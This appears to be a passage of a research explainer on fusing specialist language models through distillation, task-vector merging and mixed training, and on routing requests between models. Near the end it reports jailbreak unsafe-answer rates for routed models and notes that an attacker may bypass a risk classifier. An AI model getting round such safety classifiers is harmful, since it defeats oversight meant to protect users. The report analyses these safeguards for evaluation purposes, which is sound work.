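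Long tasks also make fusion harder, because the student has to produce new attempts throughout the process. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) proposes training the student on recorded attempts from the specialists instead. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA compromised by having the student write only a single turn in most agent tasks.

Fusion needs careful timing. While NVIDIA was developing Nemotron 3.5 Super, some scores peaked within a few steps and then declined, while conversation and vision improved more slowly. NVIDIA therefore put more weight on the fast-improving fields in the first stage. In the second stage, it removed the agent and reasoning specialists and used a frozen copy of the first-stage model to protect those skills. The smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had no fusion stage.

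*P²-MOPD* (2026) reports that MOPD can leave one field far behind the others, and that continued distillation can weaken a skill the student already had.

### Training the fields in sequence

A developer can also avoid mixing fields by training a single model on one field at a time, which NVIDIA calls Cascade RL. *Nemotron-Cascade* started with human preferences because this training shortened the model's answers, which also helped with reasoning. It then moved on to instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering.

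For *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, a 30-billion-parameter model, the developers changed the order:

1. instruction following
2. a mixture of science questions, tool use and structured output
3. MOPD
4. human preferences
5. long documents
6. competitive programming
7. software engineering

The researchers moved instruction-following training to the start because it can lower scores on Arena-Hard, while the later preference training hardly affected instruction following. They found no such conflict among the tasks in the second stage, so they could train on them together. The best order depends on the model, as the change between the two versions shows.

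In the MOPD stage, the mathematics teacher was the model as it stood after SFT, before any reinforcement learning. Some RLVR stages had shortened the model's reasoning, which can harm mathematics, so the developers used the earlier version to restore what the model had lost. The other teachers were a version trained on human preferences and the best checkpoint from the first two stages.

Distillation was also quick, raising the creative-writing score on a newer version of Arena-Hard from 40.6 to 71.0 in 52 steps. Ordinary preference training from the same starting point took 160 steps to reach 71.2. But one of the teachers had already gone through preference training, so distillation passed on an existing skill, and the 52 steps don't include the training that produced it.

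NVIDIA's researchers found that later training stages rarely harm what a model learned earlier and sometimes improve it. Ma and colleagues got a less favourable result when they trained a model on instruction following, then mathematics, then software engineering. The final model kept 98% of the specialist's gain in instruction following but only 57% of the gain in mathematics, and mathematics scores fell during the software stage. They tested only one order, and a different one might have preserved more.

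### What closed laboratories disclose

All these recipes come from companies that release their models' weights. Developers of closed models have published less detail about how they combine skills. CSET noted that OpenAI said little about how it trained o1. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI described a training mix, but it was for an experiment, not a released model.

*P²-MOPD* says that frontier models are increasingly built by training separate specialists and then combining them, and *Replay, Don't Resample* makes a similar observation. The second paper explains one example, the open model MiMo-V2-Flash. The practice may well be common at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI too, since they face the same problem of balancing fields, but the open recipes are not direct evidence of that.

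### Specialised training for a general model

These recipes show that developers consider the gains from specialisation worth the expense of training separate models. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the specialists beat the model from mixed training by 1.0 point in mathematics, 2.2 in instruction following and 2.4 in software engineering. Those gaps are modest, and much of the appeal of separate training is probably that developers can work on each field independently. Fusion kept only about half of the specialists' advantage overall, and a fifth of it in mathematics, but it lets a company combine many specialists into one general model for release.

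Some skills transfer to other tasks during specialist training and fusion. Xiaomi trained a version of MiMo-V2-Flash on about 120,000 software environments, and its scores also rose on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. When NVIDIA trained the reasoning specialist for Nemotron 3 Ultra on humanities and sociology, the specialist improved in all fields. The fused model scored 54.0 on Terminal Bench, a test of command-line work, while its specialist scored 50.0. NVIDIA's developers suggest that skills from the office specialist helped with data-science tasks. These examples mostly concern transfer between tasks that have a test suite or an answer key.

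The developers trained directly on judged tasks rather than relying on transfer from mathematics and code. DeepSeek used rubrics to reward answers on hard-to-verify tasks, NVIDIA trained conversation specialists with reward models, and Solar Open 2 had a specialist for human preferences. A fused model's conversational skill therefore comes largely from direct training.

Nemotron 3 Ultra's GDPVal scores show how much direct training can add. The model scored 23.2 after SFT and 28.9 after broad reinforcement learning, which included some office tasks. The office specialist, which learned from a stronger model's work on similar assignments, scored 49.5. The fused model scored 46.7, so about three-quarters of its gain since SFT came from that specialised training.

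## Experiments that compare ways of fusing specialists

Developers who publish their fusion recipes rarely compare them with alternatives under equal conditions. In 2026, several research teams ran such comparisons on small models. Their fused models often beat the specialists in mathematics and science, but some kept only about half of the specialist's gain in instruction following. The results depend heavily on how each team tuned each method.

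### Three methods built on the same fields

Wu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They used 4B and 8B Qwen3 models that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions, and switched off the 8B model's thinking mode. They used GRPO to train five specialists from each model, in mathematics, science, code, instruction following and software tool use. All five fields had verifiers.

They then used three methods to build a single model. The first adds the specialists' task vectors to the starting model. The second, mixed training, runs GRPO once on about 88,000 prompts from all five fields, without using the specialists. The third, MOPD, uses the same prompts to distil the specialists into one student.

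### How adding task vectors works

To combine several specialists, a developer calculates:

new weights = starting weights + λ × (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

Here τᵢ is the task vector of specialist i (its weights minus the starting weights), and λ sets how much of the total change to keep. Wu and colleagues used λ = 0.6. The table shows the calculation for two weights and three imaginary specialists:

| Weight | Start | Mathematics | Science | Instruction following | Merged model |
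|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.608 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.260 |

Mathematics training raised weight A by 0.10, and science training raised it by 0.08. The merged model gets 60% of the total, or 0.108, so its weight A rises slightly more than the mathematics specialist's did. Only instruction-following training changed weight B, so the merged model gets just 60% of that change.

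Averaging the specialists' weights is the same calculation with λ = 1/n, where n is the number of specialists. With three specialists, weight B would rise only to 0.233. When Wu and colleagues averaged their five specialists, the merged model kept about a quarter of the average gain for the 4B model and a sixth for the 8B model.

In the 8B model, accuracy rose with λ, but so did the average length of an answer, from 2,042 tokens at λ = 0.3 to 7,334 at λ = 1. At λ = 1, about 66% of the answers contained the kind of thinking that the researchers had switched off. They chose λ = 0.6 to limit this effect.

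### Similar averages, different strengths

In the table, BFCL v3 tests tool use and IFBench tests whether a model can meet checkable constraints. Each "specialists" row gives results from five models, each tested in its own field.

| Model | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench v6 | IFBench | BFCL v3 | Average of all eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4B:** start | 49.1 | 53.1 | 57.2 | 59.6 | 30.3 | 63.9 | 57.0 |
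| Specialists | 52.3 | 58.4 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 49.0 | 72.2 | 63.9 |
| Task vectors | 54.9 | 61.6 | 63.4 | 63.9 | 41.0 | 71.8 | 63.7 |
| Mixed training | 53.0 | 59.0 | 61.1 | 64.1 | 39.8 | 71.3 | 62.3 |
| MOPD | 51.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 63.1 | 47.3 | 72.4 | 63.3 |
| **8B:** start | 19.0 | 14.6 | 46.0 | 45.9 | 25.9 | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| Specialists | 39.2 | 39.9 | 52.5 | 50.9 | 42.8 | 64.9 | 53.8 |
| Task vectors | 41.4 | 43.3 | 54.4 | 51.4 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 53.7 |
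| Mixed training | 45.7 | 47.2 | 54.5 | 51.1 | 37.9 | 65.6 | 54.6 |
| MOPD | 37.1 | 41.0 | 52.2 | 51.1 | 42.8 | 62.2 | 53.2 |

At each size, the three methods' averages differ by at most 1.4 points, but their scores on a single test differ by as much as 8.6 points. Mixed training beat the 8B mathematics specialist by 6.5 and 7.3 points on the two AIME exams, although it used about 25,800 mathematics prompts and the specialist used 38,400. Adding task vectors also beat the mathematics specialist at both sizes.

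On IFBench, by contrast, mixed training and adding task vectors scored 4.9 to 9.2 points below the specialist. MOPD came much closer, as expected, since it trains the student to imitate its specialists. It did worst on tool use in the 8B model, where it kept only 57% of the specialist's gain.

Longer training may explain part of the mixed model's lead in mathematics. Each specialist trained for 300 steps and the mixed model for 800. At step 300, the mixed model was behind the mathematics specialist, which was still improving. A mathematics specialist trained for 800 steps might have matched the final mixed model, but Wu and colleagues did not train one.

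### Which fields help one another

Wu and colleagues also tested every specialist in every field. Training in either mathematics or science improved results in the other. Mathematics training raised the 8B model's GPQA score from 46.0% to 52.4%, about as much as science training did, and science training raised the model's AIME 2026 score from 14.6% to 19.1%.

The researchers group code with these two fields, but the evidence for doing so is weaker. The 8B mathematics specialist gained at most 0.2 points on the programming tests. Code training raised the 8B model's AIME 2026 score by 1.6 points and lowered its AIME 2025 score by 0.2.

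Instruction following and tool use showed little transfer to or from the other skills, and neither helped the other. The 4B instruction-following specialist lost 9.8 points on tool use, though its 8B counterpart lost only 0.9. This loss did not carry over to the fused 4B models, which all scored within a point of the tool-use specialist.

The task vectors show a similar grouping. To compare the directions of two specialists' changes, the researchers calculated the cosine between them:

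cosine = (τᵢ · τⱼ) / (|τᵢ| × |τⱼ|)

A cosine of 1 means the changes point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. In the 16th layer, the cosine between mathematics and science was 0.022 for the 4B model and 0.051 for the 8B model. The cosine between mathematics and code was about 0.010 and 0.008, respectively. Every pair that included instruction following or tool use had a cosine within 0.0023 of zero.

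Even the highest of these cosines is small, though well above the value of about 0.0001 typical of random changes to a layer with 100 million weights. With so little overlap, a merge at λ = 0.6 moves the model only a little more than 60% as far in the mathematics specialist's direction as the specialist itself moved. The merged model still did better at mathematics, so the science specialist's changes probably help in some other way. The cosine gives some indication of which fields will reinforce one another, but it does not explain how.

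### A second comparison with less isolation

Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *To Mix or To Merge*, studied the same five fields but found that instruction following was less isolated from the others. They applied SFT to Qwen3-4B-Base using 14 million examples, then trained the specialists from that model. Instruction-following training raised the SFT model's AIME 2025 score from 51.3% to 60.5%. Their mixed model scored 61.2% on IFBench, compared with 59.5% for the instruction-following specialist, so mixing the fields did not weaken this skill.

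The two studies may disagree because they started from different models. Wang and colleagues' model had gone through no reinforcement learning, so it may have had more general habits to improve. The number of prompts does not explain the disagreement, since the mixed model in both studies saw about half as many instruction-following prompts as the specialist did.

None of the four specialists trained in other domains clearly improved at tool use. However, a merge of the tool-use and code specialists scored 62.3% on BFCL v3, compared with 59.1% for the tool-use specialist alone. Training on code may therefore help with tool use only once a model has learned the basics of using tools.

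An average gain can also hide losses on particular problems. On one AIME 2025 problem, the mathematics specialist had 5% accuracy and the mixed model had 55%, but on another, the specialist had 81% and the mixed model had 58%.

### What each method costs

The next table gives Wu and colleagues' figures for the compute each method used, in GPU-hours (one processor running for one hour). The totals include training the specialists for methods that need them.

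| Method | 4B, fusion only | 4B, total | 8B, fusion only | 8B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vectors | about 0 | 5,220 | about 0 | 4,670 |
| Mixed training | 3,042 | 3,042 | 3,138 | 3,138 |
| MOPD | 741 | 5,960 | 899 | 5,569 |

Mixed training takes the least compute for a developer starting from nothing. If the developer already has the specialists, adding task vectors takes minutes, and MOPD takes less than a fifth of the compute used to train the specialists. Training specialists separately also makes it easier to add a sixth field later, because that requires only one new specialist and another round of fusion.

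Wang and colleagues found a similar reduction in compute. Their mixed run used 58.3% as much as training the specialists and fusing them by MOPD, and its average score was almost equal, at 61.2 against 61.6. When they trained the specialists for only 200 steps each, to match the mixed run's total of 1,000 steps, the merged model averaged 57.0.

### Why Ma and colleagues found merging unreliable

The studies by Ma and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues agree more than they appear to. Ma and colleagues called merging "an unreliable integration tool", whereas Wu and colleagues got their best 4B average by adding task vectors. The table below applies Ma and colleagues' normalised score to the published results of four studies. A score of 0 matches the starting model and 1 matches the specialists. In one of the four, *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) fused specialists in mathematics,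 code and instruction following built from SmolLM3-3B, a fully open model.

| Study | Model | Averaging | Task vectors | Mixed training | MOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 0.34 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 0.48 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
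| Gao and colleagues | SmolLM3-3B | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

Plain averaging did badly in every study. Ma and colleagues' results for averaging, mixed training and MOPD are almost identical to Wu and colleagues' results for their 4B model. The clear difference is in adding task vectors, which scored 0.86 in one study and 1.13 in the other.

The two studies trained specialists in different fields, which could account for much of this gap. Ma and colleagues had no science specialist to help with mathematics. Their merged model achieved 73% of the mathematics specialist's gain, while Wu and colleagues' 4B model achieved 168%. The 168% looks especially large because the specialist had gained only about four points. Ma and colleagues also used a larger model with a different design, and their software tasks could take up to 50 turns.

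The choice of λ also matters. Ma and colleagues' merged model matched their instruction-following specialist, while Wu and colleagues' merged models kept only 57% to 66% of the gain on IFBench. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *No Task Vector Is an Island*, reused Wu and colleagues' 4B specialists and added their task vectors with λ = 1. The merged model matched the instruction-following specialist at 69.5%, but scored only 35.9% on GPQA, compared with 45.0% for the science specialist. With a single λ, better results in one field may therefore mean worse results in another. The same science specialist scored 62.2% on GPQA in Wu and colleagues' tests, so the test conditions must have differed, and the size of the science loss is uncertain.

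This sensitivity supports Ma and colleagues' warning, even though merging can work very well. Developers need test results to find a good λ, and reporting the best of several settings, as Zhou and colleagues did, makes merging look more dependable than it is. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model, justifies choosing MOPD on similar grounds, saying that merging often improves one field while worsening another.

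MOPD can also fail badly. In Gao and colleagues' basic version, instruction following supplied 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens used for training, because its answers were short. The researchers gave those tokens more weight, shifted training towards whichever field was furthest behind its specialist, and updated the student's probabilities more often. The normalised score rose from 0.39 to 0.85. Ma and colleagues' version already averages the training signal within each answer, which keeps long answers from outweighing short ones.

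### Merging before or during distillation

Developers can also combine the two methods. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *No Pain, More Gain*, trained 4B specialists in medicine, law and tool use by SFT, and in finance and instruction following by RLVR. Ordinary MOPD almost matched the finance specialist, but it scored only 7.9% on tool use, compared with 66.7% for the tool-use specialist.

The researchers then started the student from the average of the specialists. After every 25 steps of MOPD, they added 30% of the task vector for each field where the student was still far behind the specialist. Tool use rose to 69.3%, and the normalised score across all five fields rose from 0.43 to 0.87. Adding the same total amounts before distillation gave 0.79, and adding them after ordinary MOPD gave 0.23. Merging seems to work best here when the student can adjust afterwards. *Strong Starts,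 Simple Recipes* also merges the specialists first, for a model that handles both images and text.

Zhou and colleagues tried the reverse order, distilling each specialist into its own student and then adding the students' task vectors. The students were slightly weaker than their teachers, but combining them gave a higher average than combining the teachers in seven of eight comparisons, across two models and four merging rules. All the gains were below one point, and the researchers do not claim statistical significance.

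The best Qwen model combined task vectors from both the specialists and the distilled students. It averaged 56.7%, compared with 54.8% for the specialists' task vectors alone. The changes produced by distillation overlapped less between fields than the specialists' changes did. Among the most heavily changed parts of the network, the average overlap was 28% lower, which might explain why the students' skills combined more easily.

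### Effects on untrained abilities

Fusion could improve a model in the chosen fields while damaging it in others. Wu and colleagues checked for this in the 4B model with factual questions and questions about document sets roughly 100,000 tokens long. None of the three fused models scored below the starting model on either test. A language model graded the answers by comparing them with reference answers, so these tests provide little evidence about judged tasks such as writing.

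Wang and colleagues found that the mixed model may have become worse at a skill closer to judgement. They showed each model its own reasoning without the final answer and asked whether the reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer. The starting model was right 83.3% of the time, the merged model 82.3%, the MOPD model 81.0% and the mixed model only 58.1%.

Much of the drop came from instruction following, where the mixed model scored 27.5%. About 93% of its answers to those tasks were correct, so it must have rejected most of its own correct answers or failed to give a readable verdict, which the researchers counted as a rejection. When the models were given only the final answer, the mixed model scored 73.9%, slightly above the starting model's 71.8%. The mixed model may have lost the ability to assess reasoning or just handled this unusual request badly.

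### When a specialist is worth keeping

Training on one field alone does not necessarily produce the best model for that field. A company that wants a strong mathematics model may do better by training it on science problems too, and Wang and colleagues recommend adding code and instruction-following data as well. Generalists in these experiments benefited from training on related fields, most clearly mathematics and science, which does not imply that training on mathematics would improve a model's essays. None of the studies included a specialist trained on judged tasks.

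When training in one field does not improve the others, a fused model has to learn each skill almost separately. In Wu and colleagues' mixed runs, progress on IFBench depended mainly on how many instruction-following prompts the model had trained on, so giving that field more prompts would have left fewer for the others. MOPD reduced the loss, but the fused model needed a specialist to learn from.

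A company could also keep such skills in separate specialists. Wu and colleagues trained a second set of specialists with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. These specialists scored within 1.4 points of the fully trained ones on every test. Several LoRA specialists can share one copy of the original model, and the system chooses which to use for each request.

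## Routing requests between separate models

A developer can keep specialist models separate and route each request to one of them instead of merging them. On benchmarks, good routers score a few points above the best single model, and most of that gain seems to come from recognising the type of task. Products such as ChatGPT rarely seem to choose a model for its subject expertise. They mostly use routing to save time and money, or to keep risky requests away from their most capable models.

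### Whole models, adapters and experts

The simplest kind of routing chooses between whole models. The models can come from different developers and need nothing in common. But a company that runs its own models has to keep all of them available, which is expensive for large models.

Adapters, such as the LoRA weights that Wu and colleagues trained, are cheaper. LoRA adds the product of two narrow matrices to a weight matrix W, so the layer calculates:

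output = (W + BA) × input

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Each extra adapter therefore takes little memory, but the system can still pick the wrong one, just as a router between whole models can.

Mixture-of-experts models also contain routers, but these direct single tokens within one model. Many of the model's layers contain a set of small networks, called "experts", and a router that picks a few of them for each token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each layer has 128 experts and uses eight per token, so only about 3 billion of the model's 30 billion parameters process each token. Developers train the experts and routers together and don't assign any expert a subject such as law or medicine. A router may pick an expert more often for some kinds of text than for others,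 but the expert can't answer a question by itself.

### What a router predicts

A router usually has to choose before any model has answered. It can predict the subject of a request and look up the best model for that subject. It can also predict the request's difficulty. HybridLLM, one of the methods that *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares, does this to choose between a weaker and a stronger model.

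Most routers predict how well each model would do. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, divide such a router into two parts. A predictor estimates each model's chance of answering correctly, and a selector picks the model with the highest value of:

(1 − λ) × chance of a correct answer − λ × cost

The formula puts costs on a common scale, and λ sets how much they matter. Suppose a large model has a 90% chance of being right and a cost of 1, while a small one has an 80% chance and a cost of 0.1. With λ = 0, the router picks the large model. With λ = 0.2, the large model scores 0.52 and the small one 0.62, so the router picks the small one. The choice switches from the large model to the small one at λ = 0.1.

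To train the predictor, researchers run every model on thousands of questions with answer keys and record which questions each model gets right. One of the simplest predictors, k-nearest neighbours, finds the recorded questions most similar to the new one and checks which models did well on them.

Judged tasks have no answer key, so a router for them needs another source of training data. *RouteLLM* (2024), an early and influential method, learned from people's preferences. It used 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, and 120,000 synthetic examples, according to *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025). The router learned from these to predict whether a strong model would beat a weak one on a given request. A developer can then send a request to the strong model only when its predicted chance of winning is high enough to justify the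 cost.

Some methods make more than one decision. FrugalGPT starts with a small model and moves to larger ones until an answer meets a confidence threshold. This takes longer, but the system can assess an actual answer. *R2-Router* (2026) chooses the length of the answer as well as the model, since a strong model with a short limit can be better value than a weak one with a long limit.

### How accurate a router has to be

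Suppose a generalist scores 70 in every field, while each specialist scores 80 in its own field and 55 elsewhere. If the router picks the right specialist with probability p, the average score is:

80p + 55(1 − p) = 55 + 25p

This equals 70 when p is 0.6, so the router has to choose correctly at least 60% of the time to match the generalist.

| Correct choices | Average score |
|---|---|
| 20% (random choice among five specialists) | 60 |
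| 60% | 70 |
| 80% | 75 |
| 100% | 80 |

A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the generalist as a fallback. If the router assigns only a 50% probability to its chosen field, the specialist for that field has an expected score of 67.5, so the router should use the generalist instead. The threshold for each request is again 60%, provided the router's probabilities are accurate.

More generally, the break-even point is:

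(generalist's score − specialist's score elsewhere) / (specialist's score in its field − specialist's score elsewhere)

Routing is harder to justify when fusion works well. In Wu and colleagues' 4B experiments, the specialists' average was 6.9 points above the starting model's but only 0.2 to 1.6 points above the fused models'. If a specialist does about as well as the starting model outside its field, the router has to be right 77% to 97% of the time to match the fused models, depending on the fusion method. At 8B, the model from mixed training averaged higher than the specialists, so even perfect routing by field would have scored lower.

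### Answers that need two skills

A single request can need more than one specialist model. For example, a good legal opinion on whether a company's hiring figures show discrimination needs both a correct statistical analysis and a sound reading of the law.

If the scores in the example are chances of success and the two parts succeed independently, the generalist gets both parts right 49% of the time (0.70 × 0.70). The statistics and law specialists each get both right 44% of the time (0.80 × 0.55). The generalist is therefore the best choice even if the router identifies both fields perfectly, because no specialist has both skills.

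The system could split the request and send each part to a different specialist, which would raise the chance of success to 0.80 × 0.80, or 64%. But this works only if each part can be handled independently. The lawyer's question determines which groups the statistician should compare, and the strength of the statistical evidence affects the legal argument. A handover between models can lose information that a single model would have retained.

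### What routers achieve on benchmarks

*RouterBench* (2024) gave researchers a common set of recorded answers for testing routers. It contains 405,467 answers from 11 models, including GPT-4 and Mistral-7B. According to *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026), 57 of RouterBench's 64 tasks come from one exam, MMLU, and very little of the benchmark tests conversation.

Researchers compare routers with an "oracle", a hypothetical router that knows in advance which models will answer correctly. If several will, it typically picks the cheapest. *LLMRank* (2025) found that an oracle for 11 models of this generation would send only 1.4% of grade-school maths problems to GPT-4 and 28.7% to Mistral-7B. Much of routing's appeal was therefore that cheap models could handle most requests.

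The models that Li and colleagues tested are newer. One part of their study used 20 models with about 7 billion parameters each, on 15 datasets. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores:

| How the model is chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8 |
| RouterDC, the weakest router listed | 61.3 |
| The best single model every time | 68.0 |
| Avengers, the best router | 71.9 |
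| The best model for each dataset | 73.1 |
| Oracle | 91.6 |

Avengers gained 3.9 points over the best single model. This was a sixth of the oracle's gain, but about three-quarters of the gain from using the best model for each dataset. Avengers groups similar questions together and needs no neural-network training, so current routers may mostly be recognising broad types of question.

The best model for a field was not always the one built for it. Fin-R1, which was trained for finance, was among the top models on programming benchmarks. A developer should therefore choose specialist models by their test results rather than by the subject they were trained on.

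When choosing among 13 larger models, the best routers beat the average accuracy of GPT-5, the best single model, by up to 4%, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. OpenRouter, a commercial service, scored 24.7% below GPT-5. It used its own pool of models, so its score depends on which models were available as well as how it chose among them.

Lu and colleagues tested 21 routers on five benchmarks and found that different designs reached nearly the same accuracy. The best five differed by an average of only 0.22 points, and k-nearest neighbours was in the top two every time. Even the best configurations scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below an oracle that always picks the best model for each question. The researchers think routers mostly learn which models are good overall, and so miss the questions where a usually weaker model is right. On their own nine-model benchmark, questions that at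 most three models answered correctly made up 14% of the total but 65% of the gap to the oracle. Using ten times as much training data, larger text encoders and more thorough training raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

### Why the oracle overstates what is possible

An oracle's score includes lucky guesses. If ten models guess randomly and independently on multiple-choice questions with four options, at least one will be right on 94% of the questions, so the oracle scores 94%. No real router could beat 25%, because nothing in a question indicates which model will guess correctly. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) describes this upward bias as a form of the "optimizer's curse", in which the option with the highest noisy estimate tends to be worse than that estimate.

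Luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Lu and colleagues asked each model every question ten times and counted a question as correct only if most of the model's answers were right. Under this rule, the oracle's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%.

Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, applied a similar check to 14 models available in August 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The models answered 294 questions of seven types, in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee ran the test twice with identical settings, and 5.4% of the marks changed. To reduce this noise, he counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right both times.

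By that rule, the best single model answered 245 questions correctly, and another model could have answered 29 of those it missed. Choosing a model in advance for each type of task recovered 21 of the 29, and choosing by language as well recovered two more. Lee adopted a table of choices that was slightly less accurate than either of these, with 262 correct answers, but it cost $3.33 per run, compared with $7.69 for the best single model.

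These results suggest that a simple table could replace a complicated router, but they probably overstate the table's accuracy. Lee chose the best model for each type of task using the same questions he then scored it on, which favoured models that did well by chance. Each type of task also came from a single dataset, which makes the types easier to tell apart than real requests are. Programs marked all the answers, so the study doesn't show whether the same approach works for essays or business advice.

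### How ChatGPT chooses a model

OpenAI brought routing to a mass audience with GPT-5 in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The router's choice depends on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trains the router on signals such as when users switch models, which responses they prefer and whether answers are correct. When users reach their usage limits, smaller versions of the models handle their remaining requests.

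Fortune (2025) reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model, and that many critics blamed the router for GPT-5's poor reception. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* pointed to a conflict of interest, because a company that pays for the computing has a reason to choose the cheapest model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI soon gave paying users more control, including the option to return to GPT-4o.

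Gizmodo reported that in December 2025, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from automatically switching to the reasoning model for users on its free plan and its low-priced Go plan. These users got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months, but had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because people preferred faster answers.

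OpenAI kept automatic switching. Its *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes a system that can move a complex request from Instant to Thinking, with a setting to turn this off. By October 2026, paying users could choose how much the model should think. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that GPT-6 Sol handles every level from Instant to Extra High, so changing between those levels no longer switches models. The Pro level uses the larger GPT-6 Astra.

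OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, use more automatic routing. Sood (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* that the agents choose a model for each task and can switch models between parts of a task. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said that one of the new options, GPT-6.1 Terra, was faster, had a more pleasant personality and would help the company offer dots to more people. None of these advantages is expertise in a particular subject.

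None of these descriptions mentions sending legal questions to a legal model or maths problems to a maths model. Subject may still affect routing, since "type of conversation" is a broad category. OpenAI has a model for life-sciences research, GPT-Rosalind, but laboratories must apply for access (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). Some models are available only in Codex, OpenAI's programming product, and in ChatGPT Work, so users partly choose a model by choosing a product.

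### Routing by risk

Companies use a request's subject to decide whether it is dangerous. Anthropic checks requests to its Claude Fable models with classifiers, which are small models that screen for risky material. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model may answer instead. Anthropic lists Opus 5 as the replacement for biology and chemistry, and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The classifiers also check files and search results, so material the user never typed can trigger a switch.

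The classifiers do almost the opposite of routing requests to an expert. They redirect so many legitimate biology questions away from Fable that Anthropic does not recommend it for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic accepts this limitation because misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic.

A router can also send risky conversations to a stronger model. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that could move emotional or sensitive conversations to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the system routed each message separately and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

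### Which model was tested, and which one answered

Routing makes it harder to apply test results to a product, because the risk to users also depends on which model the router picks for each kind of prompt. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives separate safety scores for the fast and reasoning models. On one set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's refusals, the reasoning model gave unsafe answers 0.5% of the time and the fast model 6.6%. If the router sent 20% of these prompts to the fast model and the rest to the reasoning model, the overall rate would be 1.7%. If it sent 80% to the fast model, the rate would be 5.4%.

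*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Suppose Fable would score 80% on a test and Opus 60%. If Opus answers a fifth of the questions, and those questions are no harder than the rest, the product scores 76%. That score is a fair estimate of what users get but understates what Fable can do. Someone assessing dangerous abilities needs to test Fable without the fallback, because an attacker may bypass the classifier.

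Users and investigators also need to know which model answered. Anthropic shows a notice when Fable falls back to Opus and labels the response with the model's name. ChatGPT has been less consistent. When GPT-5.5 Instant passed a request to Thinking, ChatGPT did not always show a record of brief reasoning. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company also began rerouting some Codex requests before all versions of the program could tell users. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI deliberately made quick and slow answers more alike in tone, so it is harder to guess from the style how ChatGPT handled a request.

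Even official documentation can be unclear about which model users get. In October 2026, OpenAI's release notes listed GPT-6 Luna as the model for free users, but a help page from later that month listed GPT-5.6 Luna. Reopening a saved conversation doesn't resolve this, because ChatGPT continues old chats with newer models. An investigator who does so to find out why an answer went wrong may be testing a different model from the one that wrote it.

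## Whether benchmark scores in different fields rise together

Routing between models is only worthwhile if different models are best at different things. On benchmarks, a model that does well in one field usually does well in the others, and scores in most fields have risen together as new models came out. Skill transfer could explain this pattern, but so could companies training separately for every field. Cases where a company leaves some training out, or where people use a model for something unusual, give better evidence about transfer, though outsiders rarely know exactly what the training contained.

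### How to find a common factor

Researchers begin with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, such as this invented one:

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Law | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| B | 35 | 40 | 45 | 40 |
| C | 55 | 60 | 65 | 60 |
| D | 85 | 80 | 75 | 80 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for as much of the variation as possible. In this table, the three benchmarks get equal weights, so the first component is simply each model's average. If someone knew only the averages and used them to predict every score, no prediction would be off by more than 5 points. The share of the variation that the averages explain is:

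1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from each benchmark's mean) = 1 − 200/6,200 = 97%

A second component explains the other 3%. It has a positive weight on mathematics and a negative weight on law, so it separates A and D, which are relatively good at mathematics, from B and C, which are relatively good at law.

### Why a strong factor can arise without transfer

The invented table would look the same whether the law scores rose through transfer or because the company had also trained each model on law. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calls the first possibility "deep" and the second "contingent". "Deep" means that one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. If the pattern is contingent, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they do so because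 their customers want models that can do everything.

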